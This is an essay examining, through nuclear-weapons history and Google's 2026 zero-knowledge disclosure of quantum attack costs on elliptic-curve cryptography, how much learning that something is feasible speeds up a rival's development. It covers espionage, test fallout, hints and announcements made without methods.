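But the fact that ended the argument was that a particular design worked, not just that a bomb could be built. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium, while the plans that Khariton copied were for the plutonium bomb, which the Americans had tested in New Mexico and dropped on Nagasaki. Knowing that a particular design works is very useful to someone who already has the drawings, but a country without spies couldn't have used the news in this way.

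### What the spies and the Smyth Report added

Ord says espionage is usually estimated to have saved the Soviet Union one to two years, and the museum's *Soviet Atomic Program* gives six months to two years. Khariton told Higgins it was two or three years. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes a bitter dispute between Russian scientists and intelligence veterans over credit for the bomb, and Khariton and Smirnov's *The Khariton version* rejects the claim that spies rather than physicists were responsible for it. Khariton therefore had a motive to give a low figure, which makes his high one more believable, although he was 89 when he gave it and was recalling events from more than forty years earlier.

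The estimate of two years comes from the historian Richard Rhodes and rests mainly on plutonium. According to Ord, Soviet physicists learned from spies in March 1943 that plutonium offered a route to a bomb, and would otherwise have found out in August 1945. That is a head start of 29 months, but for most of that time Kurchatov had only a few dozen scientists to use it. Khariton's group also had to check the stolen plans. It had sketches without all the calculations behind them, and repeated the American work to make sure that nobody was deceiving them.

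Saving time on physics brings the first test forward only if physics is the bottleneck. Much of the time, a shortage of uranium held up the Soviet project. In August 1945 its leaders didn't know where they would get enough, and they didn't learn until 1946 that there were large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. Before that, Khariton and a colleague had tracked down a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov told Khariton that this had saved a year on the first experimental reactor, which started up in December 1946. If the whole of that year carried through to the bomb, the hidden store saved as much time as the entire spy network did by the lower estimates.

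In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin also says that the uranium shortage, the ruined heavy industry and the needs of the civilian economy most slowed the Soviet builders, who had begun work on the physics in the middle of the war. Stolen drawings could not remove those obstacles, which required a ruler willing to pay for mines and factories. Neither the spies nor the physicists had persuaded Stalin to do that before August 1945.

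The technical report of 12 August is unlikely to explain Stalin's change of mind, because it came only eight days before the decree. Before the bombings, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had asked the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to prepare it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Secrecy Unveiled* (2014). *The Bomb Goes Public* describes it as general technical information that would satisfy public curiosity without disclosing atomic secrets. Groves also wanted it to set a clear limit on what could be disclosed, so that the government could prosecute any scientist who went beyond it. The report would have greatly helped a country starting from nothing, but Soviet scientists already knew most of it and used it mainly to confirm what their spies had sent.

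The Smyth Report accidentally alerted Soviet readers to reactor poisoning, in which the by-products of fission stop the chain reaction. Groves's staff had meant to leave the subject out, but the first printing contained a sentence about it, which they removed from the second. Soviet readers later compared the two printings line by line, noticed the omission and realised that the problem must be important. If the sentence had stayed in, they might have taken it for one more detail in a long report.

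### Why the Americans expected 1953

The Soviet test astonished Washington, and people have taken the surprise as a sign of how much something must have accelerated the Soviet programme. According to Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013), American intelligence officers, scientists and politicians generally agreed that 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb. In the best-known official estimate, from September 1948, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told the secretary of defense that the Soviet Union might test a bomb as early as mid-1950, but that mid-1953 was the probable date.

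These forecasters all knew that a bomb was feasible and that the Soviet government knew it too. Their estimates still ranged from two years to twenty, and some said never. Groves gave three different estimates in three months of 1945. In September he suggested seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need five to twenty years, depending on how hard it tried. In November he told the Senate that the Soviet Union would need fifteen to twenty if it worked in complete secrecy. Among physicists, Leo Szilard said six years in October 1945, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz said five in 1946.

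Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates of how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb, and that these were less accurate. Groves knew that the Americans and their allies had bought up nearly all the world's known uranium, and he had a poor opinion of Soviet engineers. The physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and knew how good they were. None of the forecasts explicitly allowed for espionage. They also did not allow for Stalin's power to force a starving country to build an atomic industry and to equip it with machinery taken from Eastern Europe.

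The year 1953 seems to have come more from habit than from evidence. The CIA had no agents on the ground in the Soviet Union, and Houghton argues that many estimates rested entirely on how long the Americans had taken and how the Germans had failed. Gordin points out that "five years" was the popular answer in 1945, and that people were still giving it in 1947 and 1949. The earliest date in the CIA's 1948 memorandum was 1950, five years after Hiroshima, and 1953 is five years after the memorandum itself. People who agreed on the number often meant different things by it, with some thinking of the first test and others of a working reactor or a usable stockpile.

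Kurchatov's target had been 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss it. The 1949 test was late by the project's own schedule, so the four-year error doesn't show that something sped the Soviet Union up by four years.

Bethe and Seitz's forecast gives a slightly better baseline. Counting from 1946, they expected a bomb in about 1951. If espionage saved the Soviet project one to two years, then without spies it would have produced a bomb in 1950 or 1951. The match may be luck, since Gordin thinks the physicists came close for the wrong reasons. But it suggests that a competent and ruthless government starting from scratch in 1945 needed about five or six years, even with everybody already sure that a bomb could be built.

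### How much feasibility alone explains

Hiroshima taught the Soviet physicists little about whether a bomb could be built. Zeldovich and Khariton had done the essential calculation in 1941, and the MAUD report had convinced Kurchatov in 1942 that a bomb was feasible. Proof that it worked may have raised their spirits, but the only clear effect on their work was to settle which design to build.

Hiroshima was news of a sort to Stalin, who paid for the Soviet project. Proof that a bomb could work saved at most the time he would otherwise have waited before paying for mines and factories. Suppose that without Hiroshima he had kept funding only a laboratory until it had something to show him. Kurchatov's first reactor ran in December 1946, sixteen months after the decree, and would have taken longer on a laboratory's budget. On that guess, Hiroshima brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least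 about a year and a half, which is comparable with the estimates for espionage.

That figure covers everything Stalin learned from Hiroshima. Besides showing that a bomb was possible, it showed that a country could build one in a few years, that it would flatten a city, and that the United States had it and would use it. Historians haven't found enough evidence to tell how much of the year and a half was due to feasibility alone, but the share is probably small. In 1941, before any bomb had exploded, Moscow received word that one could be built, and after a year's delay it set up a laboratory with a few dozen scientists. The comparison is unfair because Stalin was fighting for survival then, but he no longer was in May 1945, when the people running the project still asked for only 400 more staff.

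Holloway thinks Soviet physicists would have built a bomb without intelligence from abroad, only more slowly. He also thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Truman had told him openly about the American one. If he's right, American silence about feasibility could have delayed the Soviet bomb but not prevented it.

### The same report in Washington

The British MAUD report also led to the Manhattan Project, and it reached Washington at about the same time as Moscow. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, briefed President Roosevelt on it in October 1941, and Roosevelt told him to explore the idea. The British government had already decided to build a bomb because of the report.

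The two capitals responded differently because the people who received the report were in different situations. The Americans got it from a friendly government, heard Oliphant make the case for it in person, and had an enormous economy that was safe from bombing. Beria got the same findings from a spy he didn't trust, while his country was fighting for its life.

The report also greatly underestimated the cost. By Ord's calculation, the committee expected a factory that could make ten uranium bombs a year to cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than forty times as much. The committee's estimate of the running cost per bomb was about seventy times too low. This was the feasibility finding that did most to persuade a government to act, and it included a method and a timetable as well as the mistaken cost estimate. If the committee had estimated the cost correctly, fear of a German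 bomb might still have persuaded Roosevelt, but he would have been deciding about the largest industrial project in history. If the report had confirmed feasibility without giving a cost, he would have had to guess it himself.

### Germany

Germany started early too, but its government decided against a full effort. Holloway writes that in 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether he could build a bomb and what resources he would need. Heisenberg named a very small sum, which suggested that he didn't expect much to come of the work. Speer concluded that the physicists weren't serious, and the project stayed at around a thousand people. He was hardly acting on a claim that a bomb was impossible.

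At the end of the war the British held Heisenberg and other German physicists at Farm Hall, an English country house fitted with hidden microphones. The physicists heard about Hiroshima on the BBC's six o'clock news. Heisenberg didn't believe it, and suggested that some dilettante had persuaded the Americans that they had an atomic bomb. By the nine o'clock news the Germans had accepted that the bomb was real, and they began to argue about how much uranium-235 it would take. Heisenberg was very unclear about this that evening, but about a week later he gave the others a lecture with a much better calculation.

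This is probably the closest historical case to Wiener's scientist, whose attitude changes when he learns that a problem has an answer. Heisenberg had not worked the problem out properly in several years of war, yet he made rapid progress within days of the news. But by then he knew much more than that a bomb was possible, because news reports were describing a vast uranium project. He also had free time. And he produced only a calculation, which Frisch and Peierls had managed in 1940 without knowing that a bomb was possible.

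Historians still argue about why he hadn't done it earlier. Thomas Powers maintains that Heisenberg knew the answer all along and hid it to keep the bomb from Hitler. Others think he got it wrong; Peierls, who had once been his assistant, said he was very bad at arithmetic. Holloway describes a middle position, that Heisenberg never worked the problem out because he wasn't eager to build the weapon. If Powers is right, Farm Hall is no evidence about the effect of learning that a bomb can be built, since Heisenberg would only have been revealing what he already knew. If the middle position is right, the news made him care about a question he had been avoiding. Plokhy writes in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* that nobody in Germany worried more than Heisenberg that the Americans would get a bomb first, yet his first reaction was disbelief, which doesn't fit easily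 with any of the three explanations.

Learning that graphite would work in a reactor might have helped the Germans more than learning that a bomb was possible. Fermi had found that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor, and Szilard talked him out of publishing the result. After a faulty measurement of graphite, the Germans relied on heavy water, which came mainly from a single plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. A reliable yes to "Will pure enough graphite work?" would have pointed to the mistake. The Germans also had the uranium for a graphite reactor. American troops found a thousand tons of uranium oxide in Germany at the end of the war.

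Some historians doubt that the measurement mattered so much. According to Mark Walker and others, the German army learned from another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, that impurities had spoiled the result, but chose heavy water because making sufficiently pure graphite looked too expensive. Ord follows the older version, in which the Germans never discovered their error. If Walker is right, Fermi's secret would have been of little use to Germany, because the army already knew that graphite could work and had rejected it over the cost.

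Ord gives a further reason for doubt. Soviet physicists measured graphite correctly and published the result in an American journal, *Physical Review*, in 1940, but the Germans seem not to have noticed. Similarly, Soviet scientists made use of a 1940 American paper on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, only three years later, after their spies had told them why plutonium mattered. A fact in a journal is easy to overlook among thousands of others. If Fermi had published a result that contradicted the German one, somebody in Germany might have repeated the measurement, but his paper might also have gone unread, as the Soviet one seems to have.

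Even with a working graphite reactor, Germany would have been a long way from a bomb. The country still had no plant for extracting plutonium, no weapon design and no minister who believed in the project. A reactor might have changed Speer's mind by giving him a visible result. The Germans came near a chain reaction only in February 1945, when they tried an efficient layout for their heavy-water reactor and Allied troops were a few weeks away.

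### Everyone else heard the same news

On 6 August 1945 every government in the world learned that an atomic bomb could be built, and six days later any of them could read Smyth's account of the general approach. Only some of them had spies, so this is close to an ideal test of how much the news mattered compared with stolen know-how. Their responses varied enormously.

| Country | First test of a fission bomb | Years after Hiroshima |
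|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 |
| France | 1960 | 15 |
| China | 1964 | 19 |

Britain is the most surprising case, because it knew more about the method than any other country outside the United States but tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union. Its physicists had been the first to establish that the bomb was feasible, and a British team had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. But Britain lacked Stalin's readiness to put the bomb before everything else in a ruined economy.

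In 1946 Bethe and Seitz, two physicists who had worked on the American bomb, considered who else might build one. They discussed Russia, France, China, Argentina (perhaps with its neighbours), Sweden and Switzerland. Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland have never built one, although their governments had the news from Hiroshima and the Smyth Report. In the threshold model, the weapon was worth less to these three countries than it cost, even at a probability of 1. Most other states never came close to trying.

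By Gordin's count, the Americans took three and a half years to build the atomic bomb, and in the almost eighty years since, no country has built its first bomb faster. The Americans had to find out whether a bomb was possible, while every later country knew that it was and had a published outline of how to build one. If that knowledge were half the work, as Wiener's fifty per cent suggests, one would expect at least one of those countries to have been quicker. Most of them spent far less than the Americans and had fewer good physicists, so the knowledge could have saved them time even though they took longer. But the Soviet Union had stolen plans, a proven design and several hundred thousand workers, and it still took four years from Stalin's decree.

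## The hydrogen bomb: tests, hints and confirmations

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, and can be a thousand times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. American physicists discussed one from 1942, but until 1951 nobody had a design that would work. Its feasibility was in doubt for far longer than the atomic bomb's. In 1952 people in Washington argued over whether to hold a test that would settle whether such a bomb was possible, for every other country as well as their own.

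### Bohr's doubtful reply

On 18 October 1945 Mark Oliphant, who had argued for the atomic bomb in Washington four years earlier, said in Birmingham that it was now possible to make a bomb a hundred times as powerful as those dropped on Japan. The London *Times* reported his remarks the next day. According to Goncharov (1997), in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union*, such reports unnerved the directors of the Soviet atomic project. Within a week Beria had ordered an envoy, Yakov Terletskii, to ask the Danish physicist Niels Bohr about such a bomb. Bohr was one of the best people to ask because he had just come home from the United States.

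Bohr and Terletskii met in Copenhagen in mid-November. Bohr said a superbomb could mean either a heavier version of the existing bomb or a bomb made of some new substance. He said the first was possible but pointless, because the existing bomb was already so destructive, and he believed the second was "unreal".

This is about as close as history comes to an oracle's "no", and it had a limited effect. Goncharov writes that it did little to persuade the Soviet directors to dismiss the reports, but strengthened their view that the country should concentrate on the atomic bomb. Atomic Archive's *Bohr's Opinion and the Technical Council of the Special Committee* gives the same account. In December Zeldovich presented a study of fusion weapons to the project's technical council, which ordered some laboratory measurements but no work on a bomb. A small group under Zeldovich began theoretical work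 the following June.

The directors had good reason not to rely on Bohr. In September their spies had sent them specific information about American ideas for a superbomb, and Bohr, who had just returned from the United States, might have been protecting a secret. They also had good reason to put the atomic bomb first whatever he said, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off and they didn't have one yet. So it's hard to say how much his reply influenced the decision. If it made a difference, it probably helped the Soviet Union by keeping scarce physicists on the weapon they could build.

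Bohr was wrong about hydrogen bombs in general but right about the design the Americans had in mind, the "classical Super", which would not have worked. The physicist Edward Teller favoured it from 1942 to 1950. An oracle in 1945 would have answered yes to "Can anyone build a hydrogen bomb?" and no to "Will the classical Super work?" A government that heard only the first answer might well have spent more money on the wrong design.

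### The debate of 1949

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, led Teller and others to call for a crash programme to build the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to pursue one. The committee of scientists, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, unanimously advised against it in October.

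Its members thought the bomb could probably be built, and put the chance of producing one within five years at better than even. They also noted that no experiment "short of actual test" would add much to their confidence in a particular design. The United States could therefore find out for certain whether a design worked only by setting off an explosion that other countries could detect.

But the committee's advice did not depend on those odds. In a separate opinion, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing" and said that knowledge of how to build it was itself a danger to humanity. In the terms of the threshold model, the committee thought feasibility likely but gave the bomb a low or negative value, so a certain yes would hardly have changed its advice. Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, warn against seeing the dispute as two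 fixed camps, because most of the leading scientists changed sides at least once. Fermi and Oppenheimer had both supported work on the Super during the war, turned against it on moral grounds in late 1945, and supported it again by 1947. These reversals followed changes in politics more than any discovery about whether the bomb would work.

The two sides disagreed mainly about how the Soviet Union would respond. According to York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, opponents argued that the United States had to forgo the weapon if it wanted to persuade others to do the same, and that its lead in nuclear technology was large enough for it to risk being cheated. Advocates replied that the Soviet Union would eventually build the bomb anyway, and that holding back would make America a second-class power at best. Teller had put the case more starkly in a 1945 letter to Fermi, writing that if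 the bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and the most anyone could do was delay it by some years. Even if he was right, the delay might have been worthwhile.

President Truman sided with the advocates. On 31 January 1950 he announced publicly that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, and six weeks later he ordered an all-out effort. In *The H-Bomb*, Hirsch and Mathews (1990) attribute that order largely to the case of Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union four days before the announcement. Like Roosevelt in 1941, Truman committed the country to building a weapon because he feared a rival, without proof that the weapon was possible.

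The evidence got worse within months, when new calculations showed that the classical Super would need huge quantities of a scarce ingredient and that its fuel probably wouldn't keep burning even if it could be lit. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, wrote a secret history of the programme in 1952, which Hirsch and Mathews obtained in part. He thought these results would have led nearly every scientist to give up on a hydrogen bomb altogether. Under the economists' model of experimentation, the programme should have stopped in 1950. It survived because the president had publicly committed the country to it. In early 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different approach, now called the Teller–Ulam design.

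During those months, the American failure was worth hiding. McGeorge Bundy, who advised two presidents on national security, wrote in The New York Review of Books that nobody in the United States then knew how to make a hydrogen bomb, and that officials were right to keep the exact nature of their ignorance secret. The Soviet study of December 1945 had started from much the same idea as the classical Super. If Moscow had learned in 1950 that the Americans had found this design hopeless, Soviet physicists could have saved a good deal of work. Bethe was pleased to think that Fuchs's information might have led them to waste effort on it.

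### The proposal to postpone the test

The Americans planned to try the new approach on 1 November 1952, in a test called Mike. The device weighed about 80 tons and was no use as a weapon. It was meant to show that the approach could work.

That spring the State Department had set up a panel of consultants on disarmament, chaired by Oppenheimer, with Bundy as its secretary. Vannevar Bush, who had briefed Roosevelt on the British report in 1941, was a member. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush suggested on 6 May that the United States offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. He presented this as a way to find out whether the Soviet government was sincere about disarmament without inspecting its territory. The panel later proposed postponing Mike, and Bush took the case to the secretary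 of state.

Bush and Oppenheimer gave their reasons under oath in 1954, at the hearings that ended with Oppenheimer losing his security clearance. Bush mainly regretted that the test had, he thought, ended any chance of the only kind of agreement that could have worked, a self-policing ban in which the other side would immediately know of any violation. He also believed that the test would help the Soviet programme. The Americans had learned from debris of the first Soviet atomic bomb what type of bomb it was and something about how it was made, and he was sure that the Soviets could do the same. Oppenheimer said that the panel "thought that they [the Soviets] would get a lot of information out of it".

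The danger of revealing information was only part of the argument, and it went well beyond showing that a hydrogen bomb was feasible, since debris can contain clues to the method. The other part concerned a ban, which could be self-enforcing only because a large nuclear explosion is hard to hide. Mike would reveal so much for the same reason.

Officials usually answered that the Soviet Union might not need whatever help a test gave it. A 1952 letter in the State Department's published records, urging a sharp expansion of weapons development, argues that the United States had to plan as if Soviet scientists had already got as far as American ones. On that assumption, a test would tell the Soviets little, and waiting might let them get the bomb first. The assumption is cautious for planning a defence but much less so for judging what a test would reveal, because it treats the secret as already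 lost.

The test went ahead on schedule, three days before the presidential election. Afterwards the government still couldn't agree on whether to announce it. The National Security Council's *Psychological Exploitation of Certain Thermonuclear Developments* (1952) records that the acting secretary of state approved a draft announcement, but the secretary of defense objected to any announcement because it might interfere with an investigation. An announcement could add only so much to what others could learn by detecting the explosion, which had a yield of ten megatons, equal to ten million tons of TNT.

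Bundy later thought that the two governments might have missed a great opportunity for arms control. Neither ever asked the other whether there was an alternative to building the bomb. York, who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, later estimated what would have happened if the United States had followed the committee's advice in 1949. He judged that the first large Soviet hydrogen bomb would most likely have come in 1957 or 1958, after an American one. In the worst case he thought plausible, it would have come in November 1955, as it actually did, and the United States would have tested its own within a few months of that date. He expected a large stock of American fission bombs to keep the country safe in the meantime. His estimate of the Soviet delay depends on how much the Mike test helped the Soviet program, which is still in dispute.

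### What the debris could have told Moscow

York thought Mike helped the Soviet Union in two ways. The size of the explosion was a bare yes, since it showed that there was some much better way to build a hydrogen bomb, and the fallout may have disclosed part of the method. In August 1953, nine months after Mike, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. It was many times as powerful as any earlier Soviet bomb but still far less powerful than Mike. Without the American example, Soviet leaders might have been satisfied with that bomb for years. A yes can therefore also discourage a team from settling for a design that works.

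Hirsch and Mathews argue that the secret of the Teller–Ulam design was strong compression of the fuel, and that a competent laboratory could detect this in the fallout. They say Fuchs couldn't have given the secret away because he left Los Alamos in 1946. They asked Bethe whether three years, from Mike in 1952 to the Soviet test of November 1955, was about how long the Soviets would have needed to analyse the fallout and build their own bomb, and he said that was exactly what he thought. He had led the American committee that analysed Soviet fallout, so he knew what such work could find. He was more careful when asked whether Mike had led the Soviets to the right approach. He said, "I think this is probably true. I can't prove it".

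Their best evidence that debris can give away an approach comes from Britain. The United States shared samples of Soviet fallout with the British to get their opinion. According to Bethe, British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea of compression from the Soviet test of 1955. If he remembered correctly, the United States had, apparently unintentionally, revealed the most important secret of its own hydrogen bomb to Britain by sharing Soviet fallout.

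But this shows only that the Soviets could have learned the secret from Mike if they had collected the debris and analysed it well. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, the main designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague gathered fresh snow after the American test, hoping to find traces of it. A chemist then absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. The story shows that Soviet scientists knew they might learn something from fallout. It also suggests that they weren't yet well organised to study it, though someone else may have had better luck.

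In 1991 a Soviet physics journal printed a translation of Hirsch and Mathews's article, hoping to provoke a reply from the country's weapons scientists. The reply, delayed partly by secrecy rules, came five years later in Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov's *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996). In their introduction to it, the editors called the American article a polemic and in many respects controversial. Goncharov's *American and Soviet H-bomb development programmes* (1996) traces the physical ideas that led each country to the basic principle. *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996) concedes that spies helped the early Soviet work but maintains that Soviet scientists developed many of the important ideas independently. The Russian authors were hardly neutral, since Khariton had been scientific head of the main Soviet weapons laboratory for 46 years and Goncharov worked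 there.

The two sides also disagree about how likely anyone was to find the idea independently. Bethe thought the Americans had made the discovery through a series of accidents, so it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviets had followed a similar course. Goncharov's history makes the discovery look less accidental. He reports that Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had proposed something in 1946 that anticipated the later design, and that Teller came to think it a miracle that nobody had proposed the new bomb sooner. The 1946 proposal also weakens the claim that Fuchs had nothing useful to tell Moscow.

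Goncharov gives other examples of people arriving at similar ideas. In May 1941 a Japanese physicist, Tokutaro Hagiwara, thought of using a fission explosion to start fusion, and Fermi had the same idea in New York that September. Yakov Frenkel suggested it to Kurchatov in September 1945, not knowing that Kurchatov had already heard about it from spies. This idea was much easier than the one that made the bomb work, so the examples only partly answer Bethe.

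The timing fits the Russian account a little better. Participants generally date the Soviet breakthrough to the spring of 1954, about a year and a half after Mike. If the debris had led Soviet scientists directly to compression, they would probably not have continued with a different design and tested it in August 1953. But the delay also counts against York's other suggestion, that the size of Mike was a powerful stimulus, unless the stimulus took a long time to have an effect.

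A more recent signal came on 1 March 1954, when the United States began a new series of tests with the largest explosion it has ever set off. Several more followed that spring. Mike had been a single shot with a device the size of a building, but a whole series suggested that the Americans had a repeatable method and were turning it into weapons. The Soviet breakthrough came at about the same time, as one would expect if the tests had persuaded Soviet physicists to stop improving their old design and look for a better one. They also had other reasons to look, since they had finished the bomb of August 1953 and were finding it hard to make a much bigger version. Nobody has shown that the American tests of 1954 gave them the idea for the new design.

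### The French confirmation

France had been testing fission bombs since 1960, but in 1967 it still had no hydrogen bomb. Pierre Billaud, who had worked on the French programme, and Venance Journé told the story in the *Nonproliferation Review* in 2008. French weapons scientists had several ideas about how to proceed and couldn't agree on which was right. Michel Carayol had proposed the correct one in spring 1967. In September, by this account, a British source told the French that his idea was right. The source is usually identified as William Cook, who had helped lead Britain's hydrogen bomb project. France tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968.

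By then the French already knew that a hydrogen bomb was feasible, because four countries had tested one, most recently China that June. They still needed to know which of their ideas to pursue, and it took only a few words to tell them.

Suppose a team has four equally promising ideas, exactly one of them works, and each takes a year to develop far enough to find out. If the team tries them one at a time in random order, it will take 2.5 years on average to get through the right one. If somebody points to the right idea at the start, it will take one year. An assurance that a solution exists saves no time unless the team would otherwise have given up.

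The comparison is similar if the team works on all four approaches at once. Three quarters of its effort then goes into ideas that can't succeed. If concentrating on the right one raises the success rate from 0.25 a year to 1, the average wait falls from four years to one. Confirming an approach therefore has the same effect as the stolen design in the earlier model, even though it reveals no drawings or measurements.

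Limiting an answer to one word doesn't prevent this. Picking one idea out of four takes two bits of information, so two well-chosen yes-or-no questions are always enough, and one is enough if the first guess is right. A yes to "Is the third idea right?" confirms the questioner's own method, much as the explosions of 1945 confirmed Khariton's stolen plans.

This kind of confirmation is most useful to a country that has already done nearly all the thinking. Cook's hint would have meant nothing to a country without Carayol's idea or something like it. The Americans had also had parts of the right answer since 1946 without recognising them. According to Goncharov, Soviet intelligence obtained a document in 1945 that mentioned a two-stage bomb but gave no clue how to make one. Both countries had a bare idea for years, among others that looked just as promising. Being told reliably which one to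 take seriously might have saved more time than anything Fuchs could reveal about the classical Super.

The hint may have saved France years, or it may have settled an argument that was going to end soon anyway. Carayol's proposal was only about five months old when the hint arrived, and his colleagues might have accepted it without the hint after a few more calculations. Billaud had also taken part in the work he described and had opinions about who deserved the credit.

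### From fission to fusion

Five countries have, beyond serious dispute, tested both fission and hydrogen bombs, and only the first had to find out for itself that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

| Country | First fission test | First full hydrogen bomb test | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 |
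| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 |

The four followers took 5.6 years on average, against 7.3 for the United States, as one would expect if knowing that it could be done saved some time. But without China the average rises to 6.6 years, and France took longer than the United States despite knowing that the bomb was possible. Bethe suggested that the French were disadvantaged because they collected fallout on the ground and received no samples from the United States. He called China's speed a puzzle he could not solve.

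The dates depend on some arbitrary choices. Britain's first attempt, in May 1957, fell well short of its designers' hopes, and the table counts the successful test that November. Counting the partly thermonuclear Soviet bomb of 1953 as a hydrogen bomb would cut the Soviet interval to four years. The followers also differed from the Americans in much more than what they knew about feasibility. They had faster computers and a larger published literature, and each had more foreign tests to study than the one before it. With four followers and at least four possible explanations, the averages can't show which explanations mattered.

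Counting from the first fission test is also misleading, because a country may not have been trying to build a hydrogen bomb for much of the time afterwards. The Americans gave the Super a low priority until 1950. They took two years and nine months to get from Truman's announcement to the Mike test, almost exactly as long as China took from its first fission test to its first hydrogen bomb. They did it without knowing that success was possible, and they spent the first year finding out that their original design was wrong.

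The intervals look more alike if they are measured from when each country found the right approach. Teller and Ulam wrote their report in March 1951, 20 months before Mike. The Soviet Union took about the same time, from the spring of 1954 to November 1955, and France took about 16 months from Carayol's proposal. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and people often date a breakthrough only after they know which idea worked. Still, in all three countries, finding the right approach took much longer than then building and testing the bomb. In France, the search went on for years after everybody knew that a hydrogen bomb could be built.

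## Announcements that revealed existence and withheld the method

Each time other governments learned of a new bomb, they also got fallout, stolen drawings or a technical report. Outside weapons work, people have sometimes announced a discovery while deliberately withholding the method. These announcements are the closest recorded cases to an oracle answering only "yes", although their audiences usually had other information too.

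### Google's unpublished circuits

Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of internet security depend on elliptic-curve cryptography. The owner of an account signs a payment with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An ordinary computer cannot practically work out the private key from the public one. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could. Nobody has built one that large, and specialists argue about how large it would have to be. They count logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long an attack takes.

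In March 2026 Google's quantum-computing group sharply lowered the estimates of what a quantum computer would need to break elliptic curve cryptography. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the elliptic curve used by Bitcoin and Ethereum that needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. One earlier design needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits, and another needed only 1,100 qubits but more than 100 billion gates. Google did not publish its circuits, the lists of operations that the quantum computer would carry out.

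The same group had previously published its methods in full. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls that he found the main saving around mid-2025 and meant to publish it, until others questioned whether that was wise. He puts the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within years at more than 10%, but not more than 50%. If one arrives that soon, some companies won't have replaced their cryptography in time, and details of the attack might help attackers more than defenders.

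Babbush and colleagues worried that saying nothing was also risky, because people who overestimate the resources an attack needs would delay the slow, difficult work of replacing vulnerable cryptography. But they also thought that publishing alarming figures without evidence could damage a cryptocurrency, because its value depends on public confidence. They wanted everyone to believe the result without learning the method. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) presented zero-knowledge proofs as the way to do this and urged other research teams to use them.

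### What the proofs revealed

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that shows a claim is true without revealing why. Google's proofs concern point addition, which the attack repeats 28 times and which makes up most of its computation. One proof covers a point-addition circuit with at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million gates, and the other covers a circuit with at most 1,425 logical qubits and 2.1 million gates.

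To make the proofs, Google wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit as its input. The program computes a hash of the circuit, a short fingerprint that ties Google to one particular circuit without revealing its contents. It also uses the circuit to generate 9,024 test cases that behave like random ones, so that Google couldn't pick cases its circuit got right. It then simulates the circuit on every case, checks the answers and counts the qubits and gates. Other software turns the record of that run into a short proof that the circuit passed, which anyone can check without seeing the circuit.

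A circuit that failed on more than 1% of inputs would have had less than one chance in 10³⁹ of passing all 9,024 tests. Passing doesn't show that a circuit is always right, but Shor's method tolerates a small error rate.

Babbush and colleagues published the arithmetic for working out how many gates and qubits the whole attack needs. Each of the 28 additions needs about 197,000 extra gates to look up stored numbers, and the whole attack needs 16 extra qubits. This brings one design to 81 million gates and 1,191 qubits and the other to 64 million gates and 1,441 qubits, both within the totals Google announced. The wording of the claims also revealed a few general features of the circuits, which Babbush and colleagues judged harmless because other recent designs share them.

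Specialists had accepted for decades that a quantum computer could break elliptic curves. Google confirmed a specific circuit size, as if an oracle had said yes to "Can a circuit with 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million gates do one point addition?" A researcher who had been content with a circuit twice that size now knew that a much smaller one existed, and had a figure to aim at. York thought the Mike test might have affected Soviet leaders in much the same way, by keeping them from settling for their 1953 bomb.

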